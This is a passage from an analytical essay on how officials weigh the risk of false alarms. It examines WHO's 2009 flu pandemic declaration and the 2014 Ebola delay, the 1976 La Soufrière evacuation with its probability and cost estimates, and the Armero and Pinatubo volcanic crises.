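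The third charge came from the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ). *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) reported that key scientists who advised WHO on pandemic planning had done paid work for companies that stood to gain from the guidance the scientists wrote, and that WHO had never publicly disclosed this work. In an accompanying editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu* (2010), the journal's editor, Fiona Godlee, cited vaccine profits of $7 billion to $10 billion. She later conceded to Fineberg's committee that some of the editorial's figures for manufacturers' earnings were too high.

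Chan denied that commercial interests had entered her decisions "for one second" (Mara, 2010, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*). Fukuda told Flynn's inquiry that he would rather see a moderate pandemic with ample vaccine than a severe one with too little. Sencer had made much the same argument in 1976, and neither man said how likely the outcomes he was comparing were.

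Whether the charge of waste is fair depends on what governments knew when they ordered the vaccine. Vaccine takes months to make, so they had to order in the middle of 2009, while the severity of the pandemic was still very uncertain. They also expected each person to need two doses. Trials later showed that one was usually enough, so a country that had ordered two doses per person had twice what it needed. By the time there was plenty of vaccine, many people had lost interest in getting it. Some of the surplus was therefore bad luck, although governments could have tried to negotiate contracts that let them cancel part of an order.

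Flynn also warned that policymakers facing an uncertain danger may choose whatever protects them from blame over what is best for the public, which he called the "umbrella phenomenon". He offered no testimony from ministers to show that this had happened in 2009, but Britain's behaviour fits his suspicion. In May it led the calls for caution about declaring a pandemic, although it had already signed a large advance order for vaccine. The order protected ministers from accusations of leaving people defenceless, and delaying the declaration protected them from accusations of causing a panic. But a government that cared only about the public might have done the same, since a vaccine order is a form of insurance and a premature declaration could disrupt trade and vaccine production.

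### What the Fineberg review found

WHO's review committee found no evidence of malfeasance, and no evidence that commercial interests had influenced or tried to influence WHO's decisions. It noted that no critic had produced direct evidence of such influence. It also thought the critics had overlooked a simpler explanation, that public health officials are trained to prevent deaths and prefer to err on the side of safety.

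It still had many criticisms of WHO. WHO had no consistent measure of severity, and its phases were needlessly complicated. Chan had consulted only three members of the Emergency Committee before moving to Phase 5. WHO kept the members' names secret to shield them from outside pressure, but the secrecy made people suspect that it had something to hide. Five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest. WHO judged none of these serious enough to exclude anyone, and it published them only when the pandemic ended on 10 August 2010. After declaring Phase 6, it also stopped holding regular press conferences on the pandemic, when people most needed to hear that the illness was usually mild.

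The review cleared WHO, but there are reasons to treat that finding with caution. Chan had proposed the review, and one of its original members, John Mackenzie, had chaired the Emergency Committee whose advice it was examining. He and another member stepped down because of their earlier work with WHO. However, the review committee had full access to WHO's internal documents and heard Flynn and the BMJ's journalists in open session.

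The best argument against the corruption theory is that Chan had a plausible excuse to declare Phase 6 in May, and would probably have used it if she had wanted to trigger vaccine contracts. This argument doesn't require trusting the committee. It is weaker against the BMJ's charge, which concerned the people who had written WHO's planning guidance years earlier. Experts with industry ties could have made that guidance too favourable to drugs and vaccines without anyone rushing the declaration in 2009. The committee was right that nobody had shown this, but WHO's secrecy had made it much harder for outsiders to find out.

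### Counting the deaths

By August 2010 WHO had counted about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths, a figure that Abeysinghe (2017), in *Contesting a Pandemic*, describes as relatively mild by the standards of earlier pandemics. Flynn called the pandemic "milder than seasonal flu". But the usual figures for seasonal influenza come from statistical models, while the 2009 figure counted only people who had tested positive, and many people who die of influenza are never tested, especially in poor countries. Fukuda told the Council of Europe that comparing the two was "like comparing apples with oranges", according to UN News' *Senior UN health official refutes accusations of inflating risk of H1N1 flu* (2010).

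The critics also doubted the official figures. Tom Jefferson, an epidemiologist who testified to Flynn's inquiry, said that only 7 to 15 percent of people with flu symptoms have influenza. Flynn added that some patients may have died with the virus but not from it. Wrongly attributing illnesses and deaths to influenza in these ways would make the official figures too high.

Later modelling suggests that uncounted deaths were by far the bigger problem. In 2012 Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that the virus killed about 284,500 people in its first year, roughly fifteen times the confirmed count. They put just over half of the deaths in Africa and South-East Asia. Their range was wide, from 151,700 to 575,400, because they had good data from only a few countries and had to extrapolate to the rest of the world.

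On these figures, the pandemic killed roughly as many people as an ordinary influenza season, but the victims were much younger. In the United States, 87 percent of those who died were under 65. Children's risk of death was seven times higher than in a typical season, and working-age adults' risk was twelve times higher. These differences make it hard to call the pandemic fake. But even by the modelled figures, WHO's earlier forecasts were too high. Before 2009 it had often given 2 million to 7.4 million deaths as the best case for a pandemic, far more than even the top of Dawood's range.

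The estimate also suggests that people in many poorer countries had more cause to complain than the European parliamentarians who objected to paying for unused vaccine. The models put a large share of the deaths in those countries, which had little or no vaccine throughout the pandemic. The estimate came two years after the Assembly voted, so the confirmed count was the only global figure available to the politicians who condemned the alarm.

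### The Ebola emergency of 2014

If the backlash made WHO afraid of false alarms, that fear should have affected its next big decision, which was whether to declare an emergency over Ebola. The disease began to spread in Guinea in December 2013, and WHO reported the outbreak publicly on 23 March 2014. Eight days later the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the outbreak's geographical spread unprecedented, and a WHO spokesman responded that the outbreak was still relatively small. In June the charity said that the epidemic was out of control. Chan convened an Emergency Committee on 6 August and declared an international emergency on 8 August, by which time countries had reported about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000 people.

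WHO took 138 days from its first public report to declare the Ebola emergency, compared with two days from the laboratory match in 2009. This comparison exaggerates the change in WHO's behaviour. In 2009, air travellers were carrying a new virus between countries within days. Ebola was a known disease, and health workers had contained every previous outbreak, the largest of which had about 425 cases. Even an official with no fear of blame could reasonably have started with a much lower estimate of the danger in March, but by late June Ebola's history no longer justified one.

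Internal WHO messages that the Associated Press published in March 2015 are the best evidence of what officials were thinking. They show that senior staff discussed an emergency declaration in early June, two months before Chan made one. The staff worried that it would anger the affected governments, damage those countries' economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. According to one document, the countries might see a declaration as a "hostile act". Sylvie Briand, who ran WHO's department for epidemic diseases, told the Associated Press that WHO had made wrong decisions, but she defended the postponement because of the economic harm that a declaration could do.

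These reasons for delay are documented, and those the Associated Press listed do not include fear of repeating 2009. Blame still played a part, because WHO needed the governments' cooperation and expected them to resent the alarm. But in 2014 officials feared offending West African leaders whose countries stood to lose trade and flights. The European politicians who had complained about unused vaccine had no similar stake.

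The official reviews found other causes. A panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, reported in July 2015 that WHO lacked the capacity and organisational culture for a full emergency response. WHO's budget for outbreaks and crises had fallen by about half since the previous two-year period. The panel criticised the delay in declaring an emergency and the lack of independent and courageous decisions in the early months. It could not fully explain why the warnings of May and June had led to so little action, but thought officials had hoped to manage the crisis through diplomacy. In 2016 a second committee reviewed how the International Health Regulations had worked. It found little wrong with the rules themselves and blamed countries and WHO for failing to carry them out.

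The idea that WHO hesitated because of the 2009 backlash is therefore an inference. It has some support, since Chan was in charge both times and had faced a year of accusations. WHO's committee on MERS, a dangerous respiratory disease, had also met repeatedly since July 2013 without advising her to declare an emergency. But on 5 May 2014, in the middle of the Ebola delay, Chan declared an international emergency over the spread of polio. She would probably not have done that if she had been afraid of declaring emergencies in general. Polio is a weak test of whether she feared false alarms, however, because the virus had already crossed borders and nobody could accuse her of inventing it.

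The 2009 pandemic may also have influenced WHO through its effects on trade. Several countries banned pork from Mexico, the United States and Canada, although international bodies assured them that it was safe, and trade restrictions hurt Mexico badly. WHO had advised against such measures from the start but had no power to punish countries that ignored it. Officials who remembered this had good reason to expect that an Ebola declaration would hurt Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, even if Flynn's and Wodarg's criticism had no influence on them.

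## The 1976 evacuation of La Soufrière in Guadeloupe

In August 1976, French officials finished evacuating about 73,000 people from around La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. The eruption they feared never came, and the evacuees stayed away for months while scientists argued in public about whether they could go home. Volcanologists have since estimated how likely a dangerous eruption was, so this decision is easier to compare with the social threshold than the influenza decisions are.

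### From the first earthquakes to the return

Instruments normally recorded about 15 small earthquakes a month under La Soufrière. Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*, date the first increase to July 1975. In November, local observatory head Michel Feuillard warned the prefect, the French government's representative on the island, that an eruption might follow. The prefect asked for an emergency plan and issued it in March 1976. Instruments recorded 607 earthquakes that month, and residents felt 22 of them.

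People in the region had reason to be afraid, because in 1902 Mount Pelée, on nearby Martinique, had destroyed the town of St Pierre with a nuée ardente, a fast-moving cloud of hot gas and ash. The eruption was the third-deadliest since 1600. In *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises*, Woo (2018) argues that the authorities might have prevented the deaths if they had put people's safety ahead of an election due three days later.

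La Soufrière exploded on the morning of 8 July 1976. Ash blocked the sun for twenty minutes, and about 25,000 people fled without waiting for orders. The prefect emptied the hospitals and the prison, but on 10 July he asked everyone else to return to normal life. Three days later Haroun Tazieff arrived from Paris. He headed the volcanology service of the Institut de Physique du Globe, which ran the observatory, and he announced that the population was in no danger. By 22 July almost everyone had gone home, and Tazieff soon left for Ecuador.

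The volcano then became much more active. Instruments recorded 1,220 earthquakes in July and 5,989 in August. After another explosion on 9 August and more ash on the 12th, the prefect began moving people out, and by the evening of 13 August about 33,600 had left. On 15 August he ordered everyone else out of the danger zone. Another 40,000 left by nine that evening without injury, although about 2,000 refused to go.

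Officials let people back in stages. From September, they allowed residents into some areas by day. In November, a committee of foreign and French experts endorsed the August evacuation but recommended that everyone return, and the evacuation formally ended in mid-December. The volcano's 26 explosions continued until 1 March 1977, so some occurred after people had moved back. All were phreatic, meaning that steam from heated groundwater drove them and they threw out old rock. No fresh molten rock reached the surface, as it would in a magmatic eruption.

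### Tazieff's case and the case against him

Tazieff (1976) set out his reasons on 23 July in *Rapport de la mission volcanologique au volcan de la Soufrière*. The ash was old rock, and dead plants beside the fracture showed that the gas had been no hotter than boiling water. The water from the volcano had become far less acidic within four days. La Soufrière had never erupted violently in recorded history. Most of the earthquakes were at least two kilometres down, so he calculated that any rising magma would need months, and more probably years, to get near the surface. Even if an eruption began, he expected at least two days between its first signs and a dangerous climax.

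His report also listed reasons for caution, including the continuing earthquakes, the sulphurous gas and the risk of mudflows. He wrote that he had taken a "categorical" line in public to make the voluntary evacuation as short as possible. His public reassurance sounded more certain than his report.

Three scientists advised evacuation in August: Feuillard; Robert Brousse, who led the government's scientific committee; and John Tomblin, who ran the volcano-monitoring unit in Trinidad. They cited the rising number of earthquakes and what looked like fresh glass in the ash. Magma forms glass when it cools quickly, so fresh glass would have meant that magma was close to the surface. Observers put the glass at 40 percent of the ash on 12 August and at 85 percent at the end of the month.

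Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues (1983) explain in *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)* that observatory staff had examined the samples hastily and mistaken lumps of clay for glass. The real share of glass was under 10 percent, and that probably came from older deposits around the volcano.

Claude Allègre, the geochemist who became Tazieff's chief opponent, had taken over the Paris institute on 8 August and did not reach Guadeloupe until the 28th. By then the evacuation was almost two weeks old, so the two men were arguing about when people could return. On 30 August both were at the summit when the volcano exploded and injured Tazieff. The next day Tazieff said that people could safely work in the evacuated area during the day. In mid-September Allègre signed an official report that ruled out any optimistic reading of the evidence. Five days later he told the prefect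 that the ash contained no fresh glass after all.

Much of the dispute was about how much warning officials would have. Beauducel and Besson (2008), in *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)*, write that a complete evacuation needed three days, so officials could safely wait only if they would have more than three days' warning. Tazieff (1979), in *What is to be forecast*, claimed that no volcanic catastrophe had ever come at the start of an eruption, and that there was always time to act. But Feuillard and colleagues cite a survey of 16 historical eruptions at comparable Caribbean volcanoes. Five of the eruptions produced hot flows of gas and ash, and in at least two cases a devastating flow came less than two days after the eruption began.

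### What the prefect heard

On 10 August Tomblin gave the prefect probabilities, which the experts on swine flu had not done for Ford. He put the chance that magma was present at 25 percent, and the chance of a large eruption if it was present at 50 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 12.5 percent chance that magma was present and would cause a large eruption.

The warnings soon became much more alarming. On 15 August Feuillard, Brousse and Tomblin told officials that the process was "irreversible" and that a hot flow could strike anywhere in the danger zone. A day later Brousse said he expected a 30-megaton explosion. According to Hincks and colleagues' timeline, the prefect then put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000. Six days earlier Tomblin's figures had implied a seven-in-eight chance of no large eruption. The prefect also had a French geological survey hazard map by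 Westercamp, who admitted in *Dynamismes éruptifs et zonation des risques volcaniques à la Soufrière de Guadeloupe* (1976) that such maps were rather subjective.

He was also under orders from President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing that nobody should die. Beauducel and Besson date the demand to April and call it "zero fatality", while Hincks and colleagues date it to a visit on 22 May and call it a request for a "zero risk policy". An official who takes either version literally must evacuate if there is any chance of a death, whatever the consequences. The probability at which he personally would choose to evacuate falls almost to zero, because he can defend an unnecessary evacuation to the president but not a single death.

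The prefect did not follow the demand literally. In July he let people go home beneath a volcano that had just exploded. But Tazieff, a famous expert, was telling him there was no danger, and he could have pointed to that advice if people had died. In August three experts told him the opposite, and Tazieff was in Ecuador. The president's demand probably mattered most at that point, because it left the prefect no excuse for overruling a warning. This is an inference from the order of events, and the warnings were alarming enough that he might have ordered the evacuation without pressure from Paris.

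### Working out the odds afterwards

Hincks and colleagues later used a Bayesian belief network to estimate how probable an eruption was, given the evidence of 1976. In this kind of diagram, each box represents something that may or may not be true, and each arrow shows that one thing influences another. Some boxes represent hidden conditions, such as magma rising beneath the volcano, and others represent things people can observe, such as earthquakes. Someone has to supply conditional probabilities for each arrow, such as how often tremor occurs when magma is rising and when it is not. The network then uses Bayes' theorem to infer the probabilities of the hidden conditions from the observations, and the probability of an eruption from those conditions.

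Here is an example with a single clue and made-up numbers. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that magma is rising. If it is, observers report fresh glass 60 percent of the time. If it isn't, they report it by mistake 15 percent of the time. A report of glass then raises the chance that magma is rising to 50 percent. But if hurried observers report glass 60 percent of the time whether or not magma is rising, the chance stays at 20 percent.

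The real network had ten kinds of observation:

- the number of earthquakes that instruments recorded, the number that people felt, and a combined measure of the two
- earthquakes less than five kilometres deep, and continuous tremor
- tilting of the ground, which scientists measured with two kinds of instrument
- steam and gas from vents, and sulphur dioxide in particular
- fresh glass in the ash

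The team could not get the conditional probabilities from 1976 records, so it asked seven volcanologists, including its own members, at a two-day meeting in 2007. For each quantity, the experts gave a middle estimate and a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the true value. The team pooled the answers with equal weight and ran the network 10,000 times, drawing different values from those ranges on each run, so the results reflect the experts' uncertainty as well as their best guess.

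Before July 1976 the network's estimated probability of a magmatic eruption within three months was close to zero, and even the top of the range was under 1 percent. From 9 July the median estimate was 30 percent. It was slightly lower on 13 August, just before the full evacuation. The mean estimate peaked at about 40 percent at the end of the month, when the probability of no eruption of any kind was 50 percent. The uncertainty was very large, and after 29 August the bottom of the range was still close to its level before July. Hincks and colleagues conclude that the evacuation was defensible and that nobody had good grounds for certainty in either direction.

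The mistaken reports of glass raised the late-August figure, but they cannot explain the 30 percent in July, when nobody had yet reported glass. More puzzlingly, the odds were about the same when the prefect sent people home as when he ordered them out. He may have been following his advisers more than the evidence. But the network also classes any month with more than 120 earthquakes as "high", so it cannot distinguish June, with 668, from August, with almost 6,000. A finer scale might have shown the danger growing.

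There are other reasons to be careful with these numbers. The experts knew how the crisis had ended and could not forget thirty years of later science. One team member had helped monitor the volcano in 1976, and another had later run the observatory. The team says some of the estimates may be too high.

### Was the evacuation worth its cost?

The best available estimate of C, the cost of the evacuation, is $342 million at 1976 exchange rates, not counting livestock and uninsured belongings. About 73,600 people were at risk. Nobody knows how many would have died if they had stayed, so suppose that a magmatic eruption would have killed a tenth of them on average, allowing for eruptions that missed the towns. Suppose also that each life was worth $1 million. L is then $7,360 million, and the social threshold is

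342/7,360 ≈ 4.6 percent.

Tomblin's 12.5 percent and the later estimate of 30 percent are both well above this threshold. At $10 million per life, the value Woo uses for present-day Japan, the threshold falls below half a percent. The rule for minimising average losses depends on the average probability, however wide the range around it, so the huge uncertainty in the estimate matters less than it seems to.

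Tazieff's best reply is that the calculation leaves out the option of evacuating later. If there would have been enough warning before an eruption, most people could have escaped without first spending months away from home. At a 30 percent chance of eruption, waiting would have been the better choice if a last-minute evacuation could save more than about 85 percent of the lives at risk, ignoring the cost of that evacuation. At Tomblin's 12.5 percent, the threshold would have been about 63 percent.

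A late evacuation may have been feasible, since the last 40,000 people left in about twelve hours on 15 August, but it could have been harder at night or in bad weather. Tazieff himself had written in July that the people who fled the first explosion were lucky to have daylight and good weather. The Caribbean record also gives little reason to think that waiting was safe, although five eruptions with hot flows are too few to settle the matter. On these figures, the evacuation was reasonable in August. The case for keeping everyone away was weaker by late October, when the head of the institute's team on the island reported no evidence of magma and no immediate elevated risk.

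### What the false alarm cost

The $342 million was about 60 percent of Guadeloupe's gross domestic product for 1976. *Disaster Prediction and Political Decision* (1976) describes heavy losses to farming and tourism, looting, and political fights between the prefect and his opponents. The town of Basse-Terre, the island's administrative capital, never fully recovered. The authorities already planned to move its banana port to Pointe-à-Pitre, the commercial centre, and the evacuation strengthened the case, according to *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015). Many islanders came to believe that officials had exaggerated the danger for political reasons.

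Scientists lost credibility too. More than thirty years later, Beauducel, a former head of the observatory, said that winning back the population's confidence was still one of its priorities. The Los Angeles Times' *Volcanoes: Eruption Roulette* (1996) used Guadeloupe as its first example of a warning that didn't come true.

However, it was Tazieff, who had said there was no danger, who lost his job. On 6 September Allègre (1976) wrote to him proposing to abolish his volcanology service. Allègre described the service as skeletal and said that Tazieff's tastes and frequent travels left him too little time for administration, but did not mention the forecasts. On 27 October, the same day that the institute's own team reported no evidence of magma, its scientific board removed Tazieff as head of its volcano observatories, and he resigned from the institute. Outcome bias cannot explain his removal,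 since by then events were bearing out his forecast. Allègre may have wanted a reorganisation anyway, but other scientists could easily conclude that it was dangerous to contradict a warning in public.

### Why volcanologists call it a failed eruption

Tazieff was right that the explosions were phreatic and that no magma would reach the surface. In 1979 he also argued that the crisis had posed no danger of a magmatic eruption. Feuillard and colleagues rejected this and called the crisis a "still-born magmatic eruption". In some swarms, the earthquakes had climbed about six kilometres towards the surface within minutes or hours. Steam explosions near the surface could not explain earthquakes that deep. Changes in the magnetic field also fitted a build-up of pressure in a magma chamber about six kilometres down. On their account, the chamber sent up extra heat and gas, and the groundwater above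 absorbed much of the energy. If the chamber had released more power, it could have caused an explosive magmatic eruption.

Feuillard and Allègre had a stake in this conclusion, since both had argued that the danger was real. But later researchers found support for it in the chlorine that the island's hot springs released over the next fifteen years, which they traced to shallow magma. A rival theory remains, in which minerals sealed in the underground water and pressure built up without any change in the magma. Hincks and colleagues describe the failed-eruption account as more widely accepted.

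Later evidence has also weakened several of Tazieff's general arguments. He had cited Montserrat as an island where violent earthquakes did not lead to an eruption, but its volcano began a long and destructive eruption in 1995. Beauducel and Besson list four volcanoes, including Mount St Helens in 1980 and Pinatubo in 1991, where magma followed the first steam explosions by 53 to 186 days. The prefect ordered the full evacuation only 38 days after La Soufrière's first explosion.

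## Armero in 1985 and Pinatubo in 1991

On 13 November 1985, nine years after the evacuation of La Soufrière, an eruption of the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz killed about 23,000 people. Most of them lived in Armero, which had not been evacuated. In June 1991 more than 60,000 people moved away from Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines before it erupted. *Overview of the Eruptions*, by Wolfe and Hoblitt, calls that eruption the world's largest in more than half a century. Fear of a false alarm was present in both crises, although Armero was a missed warning and Pinatubo was a justified alarm.

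### A year of unrest at Nevado del Ruiz

An eruption of Nevado del Ruiz can melt part of its ice cap and send water down the valleys, where it picks up soil and rock and becomes a lahar, or volcanic mudflow. A lahar buried the future site of Armero in 1845. Five years later the naturalist Joaquín Acosta wrote that he was astonished that local people living in villages built on old mudflows had never suspected where the ground came from. By 1985 Armero had 29,000 inhabitants.

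Barry Voight, an American geologist who worked at the volcano after the disaster, describes the preceding year in the journal *Desastres y Sociedad* (1996). People near the summit felt earthquakes from November 1984. In March 1985 John Tomblin, who had advised evacuation in Guadeloupe and now worked for the UN's disaster relief office, inspected the volcano and concluded that its activity was typical of the run-up to a major eruption. He urged INGEOMINAS, Colombia's geological survey, to install a seismograph and map the hazards, and he told Civil Defence that it had a duty to plan for warnings and evacuation. At the end of the month he complained to UNESCO that nothing was being done.

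Much of the delay that followed had little to do with blame. Colombia had almost no experience with active volcanoes. The US Geological Survey (USGS) declined to send experts because it was busy with Hawaii and Mount St Helens. In June Colombia's delegate to UNESCO wrote home that volcanologists and instruments were available if the government formally requested them. The letter resurfaced almost two months later with a note from the education minister, who had taken it to mean that Colombia should ask UNESCO to stop the volcano from reawakening.

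On 11 September a steam explosion dropped ash on the city of Manizales, 25 kilometres from the volcano, and a debris flow ran 27 kilometres down one valley. Two days later the governor of the department of Caldas joined scientists and Civil Defence in recommending evacuation along the rivers that drained the volcano's ice.

In the neighbouring department of Tolima, Armero's mayor, Ramón Antonio Rodríguez, asked for an evacuation on 17 September because a landslide had dammed the Lagunillas river 12 kilometres upstream. INGEOMINAS judged that the dam would probably hold under normal river conditions, but an eruption could end those conditions within hours. A Red Cross commission also recommended evacuating the area below the dam. Tolima's governor said people along the river faced no immediate risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *20,000 Feared Dead in Colombia Eruption*. He also refused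 the mayor's request to destroy the dam, citing a lack of money, according to The Bogotá Post's *Colombia marks 40 years since deadliest volcano eruption in a century*.

### The hazard map and the cost of acting early

INGEOMINAS produced a hazard map on 7 October and revised it three days before the eruption. Both versions showed mud covering all of Armero, according to the US National Academies, which sent a team to study the disaster. INGEOMINAS also reported a 100 percent chance of catastrophic lahars if Ruiz erupted, but it could not predict when the volcano would erupt.

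Horrell, in *The tragedy of Armero*, says the map was criticized as "too alarming". His article is a personal blog post, so it is weak evidence by itself. But Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, reached a similar conclusion after a detailed study. He called the catastrophe a calculated risk and thought the government had mostly acted responsibly but had refused to bear "the economic or political costs of early evacuation or a false alarm".

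A rough calculation suggests that leaving people in Armero was a bad risk. The Guadeloupe evacuation cost about $4,650 per person. At that rate, moving everyone out of Armero for a few months would have cost about $135 million. If an eruption would otherwise kill 22,000 people, and each life is valued at $1 million, the social threshold is 135/22,000, or about 0.6 percent. The cost per person comes from a different country and decade, so the exact figure means little. Still, Ruiz had already dropped ash on a city, and an evacuation that began in mid-September would have lasted only two months before the volcano erupted. It is hard to see how anyone could have put the chance of an eruption in those months below 0.6 percent.

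The best defence of waiting is Tazieff's argument in Guadeloupe that people could leave later. At Armero this was physically possible, because the mud took about two hours to arrive and many residents could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour. But waiting would work only if someone could warn the whole town at short notice, possibly at night.

There is no good evidence that the costly false alarm in Guadeloupe influenced Colombian officials, although it was an obvious precedent. Voight's account of the months up to mid-September describes scepticism, missing equipment and mislaid letters, but does not mention Guadeloupe. His summary of the causes does not connect the government's fear of a false alarm to any earlier crisis. The clearest link between the two crises is Tomblin, who had taken part in the Guadeloupe false alarm and was still among the first to press for precautions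 at Ruiz.

### The night of 13 November

The National Academies' *The Warning Period* reconstructs the final hours, although accounts differ on some details and many witnesses died. At about three in the afternoon, Ruiz emitted a black column of ash. The regional director of Civil Defence in Ibagué, Tolima's capital, heard about it within about an hour. The regional head of INGEOMINAS advised him to prepare for evacuations, and the national director of Civil Defence told him to alert stations in the north of the department.

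The regional emergency committee met at five, about when ash began to fall on Armero, and listed the towns that should get ready to evacuate. When the meeting ended at seven, some members went to the Red Cross office. The Red Cross reportedly radioed an evacuation order to its Armero branch half an hour later.

Local officials were apparently supposed to carry out that order, but the investigators found no reports of a systematic effort to warn residents. Nobody had decided how local officials should pass on a warning or what they should tell people to do. A meeting to discuss this was due on 15 November, two days after the eruption.

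Radio announcers and the priest at the six o'clock mass reportedly told residents to stay calm and remain indoors. A woman who went to the church for advice recalled the priest telling her to enjoy the "beautiful show", according to PreventionWeb's *A lesson in vulnerability*. Staying indoors makes sense during an ashfall, but it can be fatal in the path of a lahar. Some residents said the ash later stopped, which made the eruption seem over. A thunderstorm then drowned out the volcano and repeatedly cut off the electricity.

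The main eruption began just after nine. At 9.45 Civil Defence officers in another town radioed the news to Ibagué, and the regional director tried to order Armero's evacuation but could not make contact. At about 10.30 he overheard other stations trying to tell Armero that an "avalanche" was coming. The mud reached the town some time after eleven. The National Academies estimate that local officials may have had as much as an hour and three-quarters to sound a general alert.

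About 22,000 people died in Armero. Rodríguez had asked for an evacuation in September. When the mud swept him away, he was reportedly saying over his ham radio that he did not see much danger. Others said he had imagined a slow flow that would leave plenty of time to act.

Fear of blame explains little of what went wrong that evening. Several officials recommended or tried to order an evacuation, and the people in Armero who should have carried it out seem to have misunderstood the danger. Fear of blame better explains the preceding weeks, when the government left people in the town without a tested way to warn them. Voight attributed the disaster to a year of misjudgement, indecision and bureaucratic short-sightedness. It is hard to hold any one official to account when so many people and organisations share responsibility.

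Three days after the disaster, Colombia's communications minister announced on national radio and television that Ruiz had erupted again and told people along the rivers to leave their homes. She was wrong, as the Los Angeles Times' *False Alarm Spurs Fear of New Eruption* reported. This may have been an overcorrection, but the danger also looked greater than it had a week earlier.

### Alert levels at Pinatubo

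Pinatubo had not erupted for about 500 years, and many people living nearby did not know it was a volcano. In August 1990 the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) investigated a landslide and earthquakes there and reassured residents that volcanic activity was not the cause. On 2 April 1991 explosions opened new steam vents. A Catholic nun, Sister Emma Fondevilla, went to Manila the next day to report them.

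PHIVOLCS could not tell whether magma was involved, but it recommended evacuating villages within 10 kilometres of the summit. About 5,000 Aetas, the indigenous people of the mountain, moved into camps, according to *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, by PHIVOLCS director Raymundo Punongbayan, USGS volcanologist Christopher Newhall and colleagues. The USGS, which had set up its crisis programme partly because of Armero, sent a team in late April.

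On 13 May the scientists introduced five alert levels. Newhall (2021), in *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't*, traces the idea to a scheme Tomblin devised for a volcano in Papua New Guinea.

| Level | Signs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-level earthquakes or other unrest | No eruption imminent |
| 2 | Moderate unrest, with evidence of magma | Could eventually lead to an eruption |
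| 3 | High and increasing unrest | Eruption possible within two weeks if the trend continues |
| 4 | Intense unrest, such as continuous tremor | Eruption possible within 24 hours |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | Eruption in progress |

The scientists did not think they could predict an eruption, so the alert levels described the volcano's condition and how soon an eruption might follow. Reporters and the public took "possible within 2 weeks" as a prediction anyway. Because volcanoes often go quiet shortly before they erupt, the scheme required a wait of one week before lowering the alert from level 4 to 3, and 72 hours before lowering it from 3 to 2.

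Only Punongbayan could set the alert level. Mayors and provincial governors had most of the authority to order evacuations, and civil defence officials and military commanders drew up plans loosely tied to the levels. The levels were defined in advance and gave everyone a common signal for action.

On 17 May the scientists also showed a probability tree for the next year to the head of the Office of Civil Defense and the commanders of Clark Air Base, a large American base beside the volcano. The tree branched according to whether magma was rising, whether it would erupt, how large the eruption would be, and where pyroclastic flows (hot clouds like the one that destroyed St Pierre in 1902) would go. As with Tomblin's figures for La Soufrière, multiplying the probabilities along a path gave the chance of the outcome at its end.

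The team's figures were subjective estimates, and Punongbayan and colleagues admit that using numbers made their understanding seem greater than it was. They do not know whether officials used the tree. On 10 June the team described the scenarios only in words, giving a "high" probability to a large eruption that would send flows northwest and a "moderate" probability to an even larger eruption that would also send flows east, towards Clark.

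The scientists were more certain about how large the loss could be. Every past eruption they could identify had been big. In May they often told officials they did not know whether Pinatubo would erupt, but that any eruption would almost certainly be serious.

### Persuading officials without crying wolf

Few officials could picture a pyroclastic flow, so the scientists showed them a video that the French volcanologist Maurice Krafft had made in response to Armero, with graphic footage of hot flows, mudflows and ashfall. Their audiences included President Corazon Aquino, her defence secretary, governors, military commanders, teachers and villagers. The first reaction was usually shock or disbelief, but the video slowly convinced some sceptics. The team kept all but a short segment off television because it worried about overstating the danger, and later regretted withholding the rest.

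The team at Pinatubo worried about its credibility throughout the crisis. In a television interview on 27 May, Newhall mentioned the possibility of a false alarm. Some colleagues thought he had promised too much, while officials called him "wishy-washy". The team discussed uncertainty with people who could use the information and glossed over it with people who wanted only a best guess. Glossing over it made the warnings clearer but would have made a false alarm harder to explain.

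The scientists also had personal reasons to be cautious about issuing a warning. According to Newhall, Punongbayan could have lost his job over a false alarm, and a Philippine weather forecaster had lost his for a lesser error. Newhall expected only "black marks" for himself if he spent so much of his programme's money and no eruption came. His account is unusually direct evidence that a warning carried a personal risk, though he wrote it thirty years later, in a tribute to a colleague who had taken that risk and been proved right.

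The officials they were trying to persuade had similar worries. Two of the three provincial governorships around the volcano were in dispute, and a national election was less than a year away. Among other arguments, the scientists warned officials that they could be politically, and perhaps legally, liable if they failed to act. This was an attempt to lower the officials' personal thresholds for acting by reminding them of the blame for a missed warning.

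### The last days before the eruption

On the evening of 3 June, the team considered raising the alert from level 2 to level 3 but decided to wait, because Pinatubo had been "teasing" them for weeks. They went to level 3 on 5 June, partly because of a mistaken report of new lava, and warned that they might have to lower the alert again. They went to level 4 on 7 June. When no explosion followed within 24 hours, reporters and others complained that the prediction had been wrong.

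On 9 June observers thought they saw a pyroclastic flow, and Punongbayan declared level 5. A later flight showed that they had probably seen a different kind of ash cloud. Some of the scientists thought the declaration was premature, but it persuaded more people to leave. The next day the US Air Force moved 14,500 people out of Clark. The mayor of nearby Angeles City accused the Americans of overreacting and causing panic. Large explosions began on 12 June, and the main eruption came on 15 June.

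As the danger grew, PHIVOLCS widened the area that it wanted people to leave:

- 10 kilometres from the summit until 7 June, when one province ordered evacuation to 20 kilometres on its side of the volcano
- 20 kilometres on all sides from 9 June
- 30 kilometres from 14 June
- 40 kilometres on the evening of 15 June, during the main eruption

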